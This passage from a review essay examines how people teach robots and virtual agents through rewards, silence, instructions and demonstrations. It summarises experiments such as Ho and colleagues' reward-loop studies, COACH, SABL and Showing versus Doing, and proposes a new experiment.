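In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move on the grid. They responded with a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The researchers then added up the feedback a dog would get for walking in a loop. One loop, which follows the path for three steps and returns to the start through the garden, earned +1.20 on average. For 36 of the 39 people, at least one loop had a positive total.

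People seem to have understood that a dog would find such loops worthwhile. When asked, 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. The type of reward made little difference. In a repeat of the experiment with 80 other people, 36 of the 40 who could use only physical rewards and punishments created a loop with a net positive reward, as did 35 of the 40 who could use only words.

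The feedback of 15 people fitted the message "this move was right" well, but another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. These 16 may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first, or expecting it to recognise types of ground. A robot that treats every reward as approval of a direction would misinterpret their feedback.

In the second experiment of *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), people trained a single dog that seemed to learn, although its moves were fixed in advance. After two perfect days, it walked the loop through the garden. People still gave the loop a net reward of +0.67 on average, and the total was positive for 24 of 37 people. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the average fell to about 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People had gradually reduced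 their rewards for correct steps, but were still giving about 0.43 per step on the path.

### Teachers did not correct the loops

A teacher who sees a dog exploiting a loop might change the incentives. The third experiment tested this with 540 people and dogs (or, in one version, a child) that actually learned from the feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward. The other two treated rewards as messages and used Bayes' rule to infer the behaviour the teacher wanted. If such a learner starts with a 50 percent probability that a move is right, a treat raises it to 88 percent, praise raises it to 73 percent, and no response leaves it unchanged.

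People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path. They were significantly more successful at teaching the whole task to the learners that treated rewards as messages. Many reward-maximising learners walked back and forth collecting rewards and never entered the house.

The teachers did not correct this. They reduced their rewards no more for the learners that exploited them than for the others. In one version, they gave slightly larger rewards to the algorithms that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting loops. The failure was avoidable, because simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished wrong moves taught all six learners within the same ten-day limit.

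These results are strong evidence that people do not naturally design incentives for a reward-maximiser, but weaker evidence that they could not learn to. Nobody told the teachers how the learners worked, and a dog that keeps turning around looks much like one that has not understood, so repeating the message is a reasonable response. The researchers chose a layout in which sensible messages create a loop, so the experiments don't show how often loops would arise elsewhere. The learners were virtual dogs and children, and Ho and colleagues did not test whether people treat robots differently.

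### Praise depends on what the learner usually does

The simple message account does not explain why people gradually reduced their rewards, because a correct step is just as correct on the twelfth day as on the second. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) argues that people judge an action against the learner's current policy.

They tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, people saw a dog that did badly (it walked through the green), passably (it avoided the green but took a long route) or well. In the third round, every dog took the passable route. The table gives people's feedback on the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

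| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that the others criticized. A learner that looks up a fixed reward for each action, as TAMER does, cannot represent this difference.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles an action's advantage over the agent's current policy, whereas the prosody study compared actions with perfect play. The advantage is the expected return from taking the action once and following the current policy afterwards, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. In the coffee example, crossing the rug earns 0 and the short detour earns 4. A wider detour, two squares to the north, takes eight steps and earns 2. If each route counts as one choice, the wide detour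 has an advantage of +2 for a robot that always crosses the rug and −2 for one that always takes the short detour. If feedback follows this measure, praise should also fade as the robot learns. When the robot takes the short detour half the time and otherwise crosses the rug, the short detour has an advantage of 2. Once it always takes the short detour, the advantage is zero.

The dog experiment fits this account only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual passable behaviour has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3. Under this account, people should also have been harshest when a good dog got worse, but they were not. They seem to have punished the lack of improvement as well as decline.

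The group's algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses a person's feedback f in place of the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here π is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and α is the learning rate. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback less likely. Suppose the robot takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). If θ starts at 0, that probability is 50 percent. With α = 1, one "good" (+1) raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62 percent. Silence leaves θ unchanged, so the robot remains just as likely to take the detour when its owner stops praising it.

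In a trial on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, one of the researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined earlier lessons, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer gave TAMER many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove forward. The earlier rewards had given TAMER a high estimate for staying still, and the single small reward lowered it below the estimate for moving. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. The test shows a weakness in TAMER, but the trainer had helped to design COACH and so was well placed to get good results from it.

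COACH provably reaches a local optimum if the feedback matches the advantage, but the teacher cannot see the policy and has to estimate it from behaviour. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour from any of three types of feedback (the reward, the advantage, or whether the action is correct). They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges with all three.

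Some changes in feedback may not communicate anything. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examines real-time feedback from 50 people on three games and finds that they often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different moments, which it attributes to inconsistency. Some of these differences might reflect changed expectations, but a learner that assumed every difference had a reason would mistake noise for meaningful feedback.

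### What silence means

In COACH, silence has no effect, but Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) found in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that it often carries information. They classified the 227 people in their studies by how often each responded to right and wrong actions. More than half (125) usually praised right actions and ignored wrong ones, so their silence was a sign that the action was wrong. Another 93 usually responded to both, six usually responded only to wrong actions, and three seldom responded at all.

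Their learner, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), assumes that the teacher misjudges an action with probability ε. The teacher stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems right and μ₋ after one that seems wrong. Then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-,$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-.$$

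Loftin and colleagues used ε = 0.05 in one set of simulations, with values of 0.1 or 0.9 for μ₊ and μ₋. With those settings and even odds at the start, the probability that an action is right becomes:

| Teacher's habit | After praise | After criticism | After silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responds to both (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.1) | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Mostly praises (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9) | 95% | 5% | 14% |
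| Mostly criticises (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1) | 95% | 5% | 86% |

Explicit feedback means the same thing in every row, but the meaning of silence almost reverses. In the simulations, a learner that mistook a mostly praising teacher for a mostly critical one failed to find the right behaviour in most runs.

A second version, I-SABL, infers the teacher's habit. Once the right action in one situation is fairly clear, I-SABL can check whether the teacher's silences there followed right or wrong actions, and use the result to interpret silences in other situations. With a simulated teacher who mostly praised, I-SABL identified the task after 69 steps on average. A learner that was given the teacher's habit needed 65, and one that assumed the teacher responded to both right and wrong actions needed 153.

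Loftin and colleagues also had people teach an animated dog to chase rats that approached from 12 points around a field. In the first study, SABL learned the complete behaviour in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two learners that treated feedback as numerical reward. In the second, I-SABL succeeded in 50 percent of sessions and SABL in 23 percent. The second study recruited only from dog-training forums, while the first also included university students. SABL's drop between the studies suggests that success depends heavily on who is teaching, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

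SABL and COACH handle fading praise differently. Suppose an owner who mostly praises says "good" to the detour once, then says nothing on the next two trips because the robot is now doing what the owner expects. With the settings in the table, SABL's estimate of the probability that the detour is right rises from 50 to 95 percent after the praise, then falls to 76 percent after the first silent trip and 33 percent after the second. COACH would keep the detour. I-SABL could learn that this owner also stays silent after right actions, but it assumes that this habit is constant throughout the lesson. A better model would interpret silence as "wrong" early in the lesson and "as usual" later.

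### Showing a task and doing it

People also change their demonstrations when they want somebody to learn from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this in three steps. A person who is simply *doing* a task is noisily rational. An *observer* who sees route j uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each reward function R is. A person who is *showing* the task chooses a route by how well it would lead such an observer to the right answer:

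$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

In this formula, α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most informative route.

Suppose one table is ahead of the robot and to the left, and another is ahead and to the right. An owner who wants the left table can reach it in two steps, by going left and then ahead or ahead and then left. Going ahead first is less clear, because it is also a sensible way to start towards the right table. To use invented numbers, suppose an owner who wants the left table takes each route 45 percent of the time, while one who wants the right table mistakenly takes the left-first route 2 percent of the time and the ahead-first route 8 percent of the time. An observer who initially considers the tables equally likely is then 96 percent sure of the left table after seeing the left-first route and 85 percent sure after seeing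 the other. With α = 10, an owner who is showing the task goes left first 77 percent of the time, while one who is just doing it has no preference.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. The "doing" group was paid for reaching the goal, and the "showing" group for how well a partner who saw their moves could find it. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took the more informative route, on up to three trials per goal. The average was 1.82 for the showing group and 1.05 for the doing group, even though every route ended at the goal and so already revealed its location. For the third goal, the showing group swerved more often, which the model had not predicted.

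The second experiment tested whether people could teach rules that apply on other grids. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and the goal was worth 10 points. All 58 participants collected points, but some also knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

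People who were showing walked over a greater variety of coloured tiles and stayed on safe coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. They also returned to earlier tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were doing. They lost no points for this, because steps carried no penalty and they circled on safe tiles.

The researchers then gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. It recovered the true reward function more accurately from people who were showing, even though it had no model of teaching.

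The researchers probably helped the algorithm by not allowing it to give any coloured tile a positive value. Without that rule, the obvious explanation for someone circling on an orange tile would be that orange tiles earn points. Behavioural cloning would have a different problem, because it would copy the circling.

### Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching

If people choose demonstrations to be informative, a robot could learn more by taking this into account. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when the robot is wrong about how a person demonstrates. A *literal* person just does the task, and a literal robot assumes that the person is doing so. A *pedagogic* person chooses demonstrations that would inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is doing that.

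In one example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine but not whether grass is. If grass is fine, a literal person takes either route half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is off limits, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, now gives a one-in-three chance that grass is fine. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, rules it out. If the person was pedagogic, the literal robot is too unsure that grass is off limits, but more evidence can correct this. If the person was literal and just happened to choose the pavement, the pedagogic robot may be wrongly certain that grass is off limits.

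Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where a person and a robot share a goal, a pedagogic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. The proof starts with the first pair and changes one partner at a time. Replacing the pedagogic robot with a literal one cannot make the pair do worse, because a literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person. Replacing the literal person with a pedagogic one cannot make the pair do worse either, because a pedagogic person by definition teaches a literal robot at least as well as a literal person does. If the robot then becomes pedagogic too, the pair again does at least as well, because a pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person. The proof allows people to be irrational, as long as their attempts to teach do not make the pair do worse.

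In theory, then, a pedagogic robot is still the better choice when people are teaching. Milli and Dragan tested this with the coloured-tile demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot guessed the reward function slightly more often than the pedagogic robot, though not significantly so. The model of a literal person was the better description of 89.7 percent of the people who were doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 percent of those who were showing it.

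This mixture explains only part of the result. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 percent of people were pedagogic, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 percent, still higher than the literal robot's. Real people must therefore differ from the model in other ways that lower the pedagogic robot's accuracy more.

Fitting the model more closely to people's behaviour did not improve goal inference and can make it worse. A model may predict behaviour better because it captures details that do not distinguish one goal from another. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two possible goals and nine observations. From their figures, the model that predicts the observations better gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the worse predictor.

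A robot should take demonstrations literally but treat rewards as messages, because it does best by starting from what people do without special effort. When people demonstrate a task, they at least do it, and some exaggerate their actions to make it clearer. They use rewards to say whether they approve. A robot that maximises those rewards treats them as carefully designed incentives, which the teachers in Ho and colleagues' experiments did not provide.

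### One owner, two signals

None of these experiments let people both demonstrate and give rewards, but their models can be combined. For example, the robot that starts with even odds that the rug matters and assumes β = 1 raises that probability to 89 percent after the owner demonstrates the detour. If the robot later crosses the rug and the owner, who misjudges 5 percent of actions, says "bad", the probability rises to 99 percent. If the owner says nothing, the probability rises to 98 percent for an owner who mostly praises, falls to 57 percent for one who mostly criticises, and stays at 89 percent for one who usually responds to both right and wrong actions. A robot that misreads the owner's silence could therefore undo most of what it learned from the demonstration.

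Demonstrations could also help the robot learn what the owner's silence means. I-SABL can infer a teacher's habits only once the right action is known somewhere, and a demonstration provides that at the start. The robot could repeat the demonstrated route, try a different one, and compare the owner's responses. Feedback could also help the robot interpret exaggerated demonstrations. If the owner circled on a patch of floor to show that it was safe, the robot could leave out the circling and see whether the owner objects.

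This calculation treats the two signals as independent, but they may not be. An owner who has just demonstrated the detour may expect the robot to know it, and so praise the robot less for getting it right and criticize it more for getting it wrong. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that feedback can concern a particular action, a wrong guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help. After a demonstration, "bad" might mean "that was the wrong route" or "you did not pay attention".

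Adding the two signals together as points would be risky, because the robot cannot learn from either the demonstrations or the praise how many points a "good" is worth. Suppose it has inferred from demonstrations that reaching the table earns 10 points and each step loses 1. It then adds points for the owner's praise of each forward step, and discounts future points by a factor of 0.95 per step. If it counts each "good" as 3 points, finishing from one step away is worth 12 and stepping back and forth forever is worth about 9, so it delivers the coffee. If it counts each "good" as 4 points, finishing is worth 13 and the loop about 19, so it keeps stepping back and forth.

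## How teachers choose between judging, instructing and demonstrating

An owner who sees the coffee robot step onto the rug can say "bad", tell it to go north, or take the controls and steer it around. The teachers in Ho and colleagues' experiments could not choose, because each experiment offered only one signal. When people can choose, they tend to judge a robot that succeeds and tell it what to do when it fails. It is less clear when they will make the effort to demonstrate, and the findings on whether demonstration or feedback comes first differ between two studies that offered both.

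### Marks for successes, instructions for errors

In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed 62 people six videos of a robot arm making a salad, each about 20 seconds long, and asked them to help the robot perform better. After responding to each video, people rated the robot's performance from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor).

| What the robot did | Mean rating |
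| --- | --- |
| Added tomatoes correctly | 1.27 |
| Added lettuce correctly | 1.84 |
| Spilled onion outside the bowl | 3.76 |
| Failed to close its gripper on the cup of tomatoes | 3.90 |
| Poured from an empty cup | 4.05 |
| Added dishwasher pods | 4.34 |

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two interfaces. With the first, 32 people chose for each video whether to give good/bad marks or instructions, and could respond up to five times with that kind of signal. The instructions were to move in one of four directions, open or close the gripper, or "none". With the second interface, 30 people typed whatever they liked. Both groups also marked the stretch of video that each response was about.

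People who had to choose between judging and instructing tended to judge the robot's successes and give instructions after its errors. The options almost guaranteed that people would judge successes, because the only sensible instruction for a robot that has just added lettuce correctly is "none". Their response to errors is more informative, since they could easily have pressed "bad", but many instead looked for the action that would have fixed the error. A choice among seven instructions can also carry up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with one bit for a judgment.

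Errors changed people's responses in other ways too:

| Responses to errors, compared with successes | Marks or instructions | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stretch of video addressed | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p = 0.043) |
| Detail | More instructions (p < 0.001) | Longer comments (p < 0.001) |
| Time spent | Longer (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.67) |

The evidence that free-text comments addressed a shorter stretch is weak. The data are only 2.3 times as likely if errors make a difference as if they don't (a Bayes factor of 2.3). The effect may have been small because some people criticised the successes. One said the robot should have started with the tomatoes, and another wanted it to pour into the exact centre of the bowl.

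The difference in time may also be due more to how the buttons work than to how carefully people teach. Pressing "good" for a whole video takes a moment, but giving an instruction requires finding the point where the robot should have acted differently. Typing a comment takes a while in either case.

Huang and colleagues also report that when people using the buttons rated a performance as worse, they addressed shorter stretches, spent more time and chose instructions more often. However, the reported p-values for time fit a calculation over all six videos, so the correlation with time may mostly reflect the difference between success and failure. People used good/bad marks more often for the dishwasher pods, the worst-rated error, than for any other error, which goes against the trend toward instructions.

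One participant explained that the pod error "is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". "Move left" might have steered the arm to a better cup, but neither that nor "bad" would have taught the robot that detergent is not food. A robot that treated "bad" as a low score for its last movement might learn to avoid the cup on the right, then pour in the pods again when someone moved them to the left. In the free-text group, one person wrote that dishwasher pods do not belong in the salad. The people who pressed "bad" may have wanted to say the same thing but had no button for it.

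Many free-text comments only reported what had gone wrong, such as that the robot had missed the bowl, without saying how to fix it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask a follow-up question. A few people also encouraged the robot after it failed to grasp the tomatoes, with comments such as "you'll get it next time". A learner that only counted friendly words would treat this as praise for leaving the gripper open.

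Participants in the study could not give demonstrations, because the researchers wanted them to respond to the same amount of robot behaviour whichever signal they chose. People give a mark or an instruction after one attempt, while a preference comparison needs at least two attempts and a demonstration needs none. Excluding demonstrations makes the comparison between marks and instructions cleaner, but it leaves open whether the people who chose "close gripper" would have preferred to close it themselves.

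### What the choice tells the robot

The videos were recordings, so the robot could not improve. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Chi and Malle studied a live interaction in which people taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. The robot proposed actions, and people could evaluate them or instruct it. 89.5 percent of the teachers did both. They adapted their teaching to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. According to Huang and colleagues, they instructed the robot less often as it made fewer inappropriate responses. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), Chi and Malle add that the choice depended on how much people had come to trust the robot.

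If people choose signals in this way, their choice is evidence about how well the robot did. Suppose, using invented figures, that an owner gives an instruction after 70 percent of the robot's wrong moves and 20 percent of its right ones, and otherwise judges the move. If the robot starts by treating its last move as equally likely to be right or wrong, an instruction, whatever its content, raises the probability that the move was wrong to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78 percent. A judgement lowers it to 27 percent, and the robot should then update again on whether the judgement was good or bad.

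Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, built a learner that accepts both instructions and judgements but does not learn from the teacher's choice between them. Despite the title, its teachers name single actions instead of performing the task. The learner plans using an estimate of the reward function. After an instruction, it adjusts the estimate so that its plan makes the named action more likely. After a judgement, it makes its last action more or less likely in proportion to the score, much as COACH does, but it adjusts the reward estimate instead of changing the policy directly.

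The researchers tested the learner with simulated teachers on a grid of 50 squares, where it had to reach a goal without entering prohibited squares. The exact mixture of instruction and evaluation mattered only a little. More instruction tended to keep the learner out of prohibited squares, while more evaluation tended to get it to the goal. The best compromise was 70 percent instruction and 30 percent evaluation.

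These teachers chose between the signals at random and judged each action against ideal behaviour. Real teachers who instruct when the robot most needs it might do better. But in a separate test, teachers whose judgements depended on the learner's current policy produced less consistent results. The learner either reached the goal while breaking rules or kept the rules but seldom reached the goal, depending on how much weight it gave to future reward. MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment suggests that people's judgements also depend on what the learner usually does, so the mixture of signals might work less well with people.

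### Demonstrations and feedback on a budget

Christofi and Baraka's 2024 study, *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback*, gave 58 people a limited budget of demonstrations and evaluative feedback for teaching a simulated robot arm three reaching tasks. People tended to give feedback earlier than demonstrations. Knox and colleagues had found that feedback worked better after demonstration, so the order people prefer may not be the most effective.

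Feedback can come "earlier" on average even when a lesson begins with a demonstration. This happens, for example, when someone demonstrates once, gives feedback three times and then demonstrates twice more.

Limited time also gives people a reason to delay demonstrations. Suppose the coffee robot serves four rooms and fails in one of them, and its owner has time for only one demonstration. Demonstrating in a room chosen at random has a one-in-four chance of helping. If the owner first watches and judges an attempt in each room, they can demonstrate in the one where the robot fails. With unlimited time, the owner could demonstrate in all four rooms without checking first. But an early demonstration can improve every later attempt, so waiting is not always better.

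Christofi and Baraka also report, as a preliminary result, that gender may influence teaching strategy. Their study had 58 participants, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone designs a robot around it. Even if half the participants were women and half were men, the difference between the groups would have to be at least about three quarters of a standard deviation for a study of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Examining several characteristics also makes false positives more likely. If researchers test five characteristics that have no effect, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 percent.

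Gender could also stand in for something else, such as experience with machines. *CHARM* (2025) collected feedback from 46 people in a public space and found that patterns in the feedback correlated with people's characteristics, especially their experience with robots and their education. Knowing these characteristics made their feedback easier to predict. A household robot would do better to learn its owner's habits, as Loftin and colleagues' I-SABL does.

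If gender does matter, it could also explain some of the differences between the interfaces in the salad study, where women made up 24 of the 30 people who typed comments but only 17 of the 32 who used buttons. The comparison of errors with successes is less affected by this imbalance because everyone responded to both.

### What people say they would do

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked people how they would teach without restrictions such as a budget or a fixed set of buttons. Thirty-four people watched recordings of two simulated robots learning by reinforcement. One, a Q-learner like Sophie, had to clean up dirt without breaking vases and then leave the room. The other, a robot arm, had to push a box of medication within a patient's reach. Each recording had three parts, from early, middle and late in training. After each part, people wrote how they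 would help the robot learn the task better if they could, giving 204 responses in total.

Hilpert and colleagues sorted these into a framework they call TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A *trigger* is the behaviour that prompts the teacher to act. There are eight kinds, depending on whether the behaviour is a pattern or a one-off, whether the teacher wants it, and whether the teacher compares it with what the task requires or with the robot's own past or expected behaviour. For example, a robot that finds dirt only by wandering around is persistently failing by the standards of the task. If a robot's aim has improved a lot, it may still miss, but it is doing well compared with its past behaviour.

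People in the TOSS study judged robots both against the robot's own past performance and by the task alone. The first standard fits the dog experiment, in which people praised a passable route more after seeing a dog perform badly. A learner that always assumes one standard, as TAMER and COACH do, will therefore misread some judgements.

An *objective* is what the teacher wants to change. It can concern how the robot moves (more slowly or more precisely), what it achieves (cleaning the nearest dirt first) or what it knows (where the vases are). A *signal* is how the teacher would communicate this. The responses contained five kinds:

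| Signal | What the teacher would do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluative feedback | Approve or disapprove | Giving positive feedback when the robot turns towards the mess |
| Corrective advice | Suggest a change to what the robot did | Slowing the arm down |
| Demonstration | Supply a whole course of action to follow | Going along one row to the edge, then back along the next |
| Information sharing | State facts about the task or surroundings | Providing a map of the dirt and furniture |
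| Withholding | Deliberately do nothing | Leaving things where they are once the robot starts learning the best route |

A *strategy* is the teacher's overall plan. Some people would coach the robot by responding to its behaviour. Others would alter the robot by adding, say, a sensor or a better gripper, or make the task easier by removing some of the vases. People might also leave the robot to explore alone, or merely supervise it once it seemed to have mastered the task.

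One sentence of a response can contain all four parts. For example, one person would encourage shorter, more precise movements because the arm sometimes moved dramatically sideways. The trigger is an occasional failure, the objective is precision, the signal is corrective advice and the strategy is coaching. Other responses leave out some parts. A person who removes vases before the robot has hit any is not responding to a failure and sends no signal.

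This kind of help could make a robot worse at learning what its owner wants. If the owner rolls up the rug every time the coffee robot comes through, the robot never spills coffee on it and gets no evidence that rugs matter. A similar problem arises when people withhold a response. They can explain in a survey that they are leaving the robot alone to test it, but the robot itself receives no signal.

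This framework helps explain the dishwasher pods case. Teachers wanted to change what the robot knew, and the natural way to do that was to share information, but the button interface let them give only marks or movements. Before concluding that people prefer to judge conceptual errors, researchers should test whether the bad marks disappear when teachers can also state a fact.

The responses are weaker evidence about demonstration than the table suggests, because nobody performed a task. Under the usual definition, telling a robot to go along one row and back along the next is an instruction or a series of instructions. It doesn't show whether the person who wrote it would have been happy to steer the robot through the whole room or would have found that far too tedious.

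Hilpert and colleagues argue that lay teachers arrived at these signals spontaneously, which supports the signals that robotics researchers already use. But the participants had read an introduction to robot learning, and *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same survey explained the robots' rewards and asked people to interpret how the robots were learning. It is therefore not very surprising that some suggested "clearer rewards and penalties" or assumed that the robot could use a map. Nothing in the introduction obviously suggests removing the vases, so the wish to change the task or the robot is more likely to have been spontaneous.

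### Whether live teaching hides what people want

Hilpert and colleagues had people watch without intervening, to try to remove what they call a "reactive mask". They argue that when a teacher in a live lesson sees the robot misinterpret a signal, the teacher changes the signal to suit the robot. A log of the lesson then records how people cope with a particular learner, which hides how they would like to teach.

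In two earlier studies, a researcher who looked only at the end of the lesson would have underestimated what people wanted to do. Perry's teachers reduced their lessons to something like programming once they saw how little Mable understood, and Sophie's players stopped attaching rewards to objects when this made no difference.

Hilpert and colleagues cite the salad experiment as evidence that teachers change their signals to compensate for a robot's flaws, but it does not fit that argument well. The robot in that experiment was a recording, so teachers could not discover how it interpreted their signals. People responded differently to errors and successes, as did participants in the TOSS study.

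The adapted teaching is also worth studying because a working robot will receive it. An owner who finds that the coffee robot ignores pointing will stop pointing, even if they would have chosen pointing in a survey. Responses like those in the TOSS study can help designers decide which signals a robot should accept, but designers need live lessons to find out how people will use those signals.

A bigger problem is that what people say they would do may differ from what they do. In a survey, proposing a new sensor takes little effort, and describing a demonstration is as easy as describing a mark. Someone who intends to coach a robot patiently may end up pressing "bad" after it makes many mistakes. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people rewarded the dog's loop much less after a week of apparently perfect behaviour than their responses to isolated moves implied, so single responses were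 a poor guide to how people would behave later in a lesson. Hilpert and colleagues (2025) themselves caution that what people report may reflect only indirectly how they interpret a learner.

Researchers could check this by asking people how they would teach a robot, then having them teach one that can receive every kind of signal they named. Half could teach a robot that responds well, and half one that often misinterprets them. If people depart from their plans because they have to compensate for the robot's mistakes, their plans should match their teaching much better with the good learner. If the match is poor with both, the plans themselves were poor predictions of how people teach.

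### Early feedback or late feedback

The budget study conflicts with the Arizona drone study, in which 62.5 percent of rewards came in the last third of the lesson while demonstration held steady. The two studies differed in almost everything that might affect the order:

| | Drone study | Budget study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers | 12 | 58 |
| Learner | A hidden person | A learning algorithm |
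| Task | Find cargo boats, measure their radiation and report | Three reaching tasks with an arm |
| Limit on signals | None reported | A fixed budget |
| Feedback, relative to demonstration | Later | Earlier |

Most of the other evidence is consistent with the drone study. In the salad experiment and in Chi and Malle's healthcare setting, people told the robot what to do when it did badly and judged it more when it did well. A robot that is learning usually does badly first, so people who teach this way would instruct early and judge late. Kaochar and colleagues expected something similar before they ran the drone study, because they had concluded from earlier work that reward was best for refinements that are hard to teach in other ways.

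Hilpert and colleagues see a parallel between their results and the budget study, because teachers may coach a robot until it seems to stop improving and then change the task or the robot itself. But a change of this kind, such as removing a vase, is not a demonstration. Their own account of how teachers match signals to problems suggests the opposite order, with demonstration first. They write that aimless wandering calls for information or a demonstration, while imprecise behaviour calls for feedback or advice, and an untrained robot usually wanders before it becomes merely imprecise.

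Differences between the learners may explain part of the conflict. The drone did little without a command, so its teachers had few early attempts to judge. The arm must have been making attempts before most of the demonstrations, or people would have had nothing to give feedback on. The drone's hidden player was also an adult who could understand a procedure after seeing it once, so an early demonstration was worthwhile and soon gave the teacher something to praise. A learning algorithm may need several demonstrations before anyone notices a difference.

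Demonstrating also took little extra work in the drone study, because teachers had to command the plane anyway. Demonstrating a reach takes more work than judging one, since it usually means guiding an arm along a whole path rather than pressing a key. People may well try the easy signal first and demonstrate only if it fails, especially on a budget. In *Towards Engaging Teaching Interfaces for Mobile Robots* (Bhandari, Sero and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, 20 people who taught a mobile robot simple navigation clearly preferred demonstrations to feedback. The researchers had modelled the interface on how people interact with dogs, and showing a robot a route may take little more effort than walking a dog along it. However, people can prefer demonstrations and still give feedback first.

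The tasks differ in what an agent can learn from a teacher's marks. When an arm reaches for a target, the teacher can see whether each movement brings it closer, so even a few early marks are useful. The drone first had to learn what to look for, and it could not learn that from marks.

None of these differences explains both results equally well. A budget gives people a reason to save demonstrations, but the lack of one does not explain why the drone's teachers waited to give rewards. The likeliest explanation is that the drone's teachers had little to judge at first, while the arm's teachers found demonstrations too valuable or too laborious to use straight away. Part of the conflict may also be due to chance, since there were only 12 drone teachers.

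### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could independently vary the number of signals allowed, the effort of demonstrating and the learner's competence. Every teacher would train a simulated arm that makes 30 attempts without waiting for a command. After each attempt, the teacher could judge it, demonstrate or do nothing. Half the teachers could give only ten signals in total, and the rest could give as many as they liked. Half would demonstrate by dragging the arm to its destination in a few seconds, and half would have to steer each joint with keys. The arm would succeed on 20 percent of its attempts for half the teachers and on 80 percent for the rest.

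Those success rates should be scripted and constant. A real learner improves during the lesson, so researchers can't tell whether people judge more because the robot has improved or because they have been teaching longer. Better teachers would also produce more competent robots, which would confuse cause and effect. Teachers may still believe that a scripted robot is learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found several in which people changed their teaching in response to robots whose behaviour was fixed in advance.

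Dallas and colleagues also point out that teachers can see only a robot's behaviour, and that some robots update after every step while others wait until the lesson ends. A teacher who sees no change after a demonstration may switch to feedback for that reason alone. The arm should therefore appear to update at the same moment in every group, for instance by pausing briefly after each signal.

Each person would teach two tasks in random order. One would be reaching for a target. The other would require a concept, such as putting only edible things into a bowl. Researchers should record how often people mark or demonstrate per attempt in each third of the lesson. The explanations then make different predictions:

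| Explanation | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
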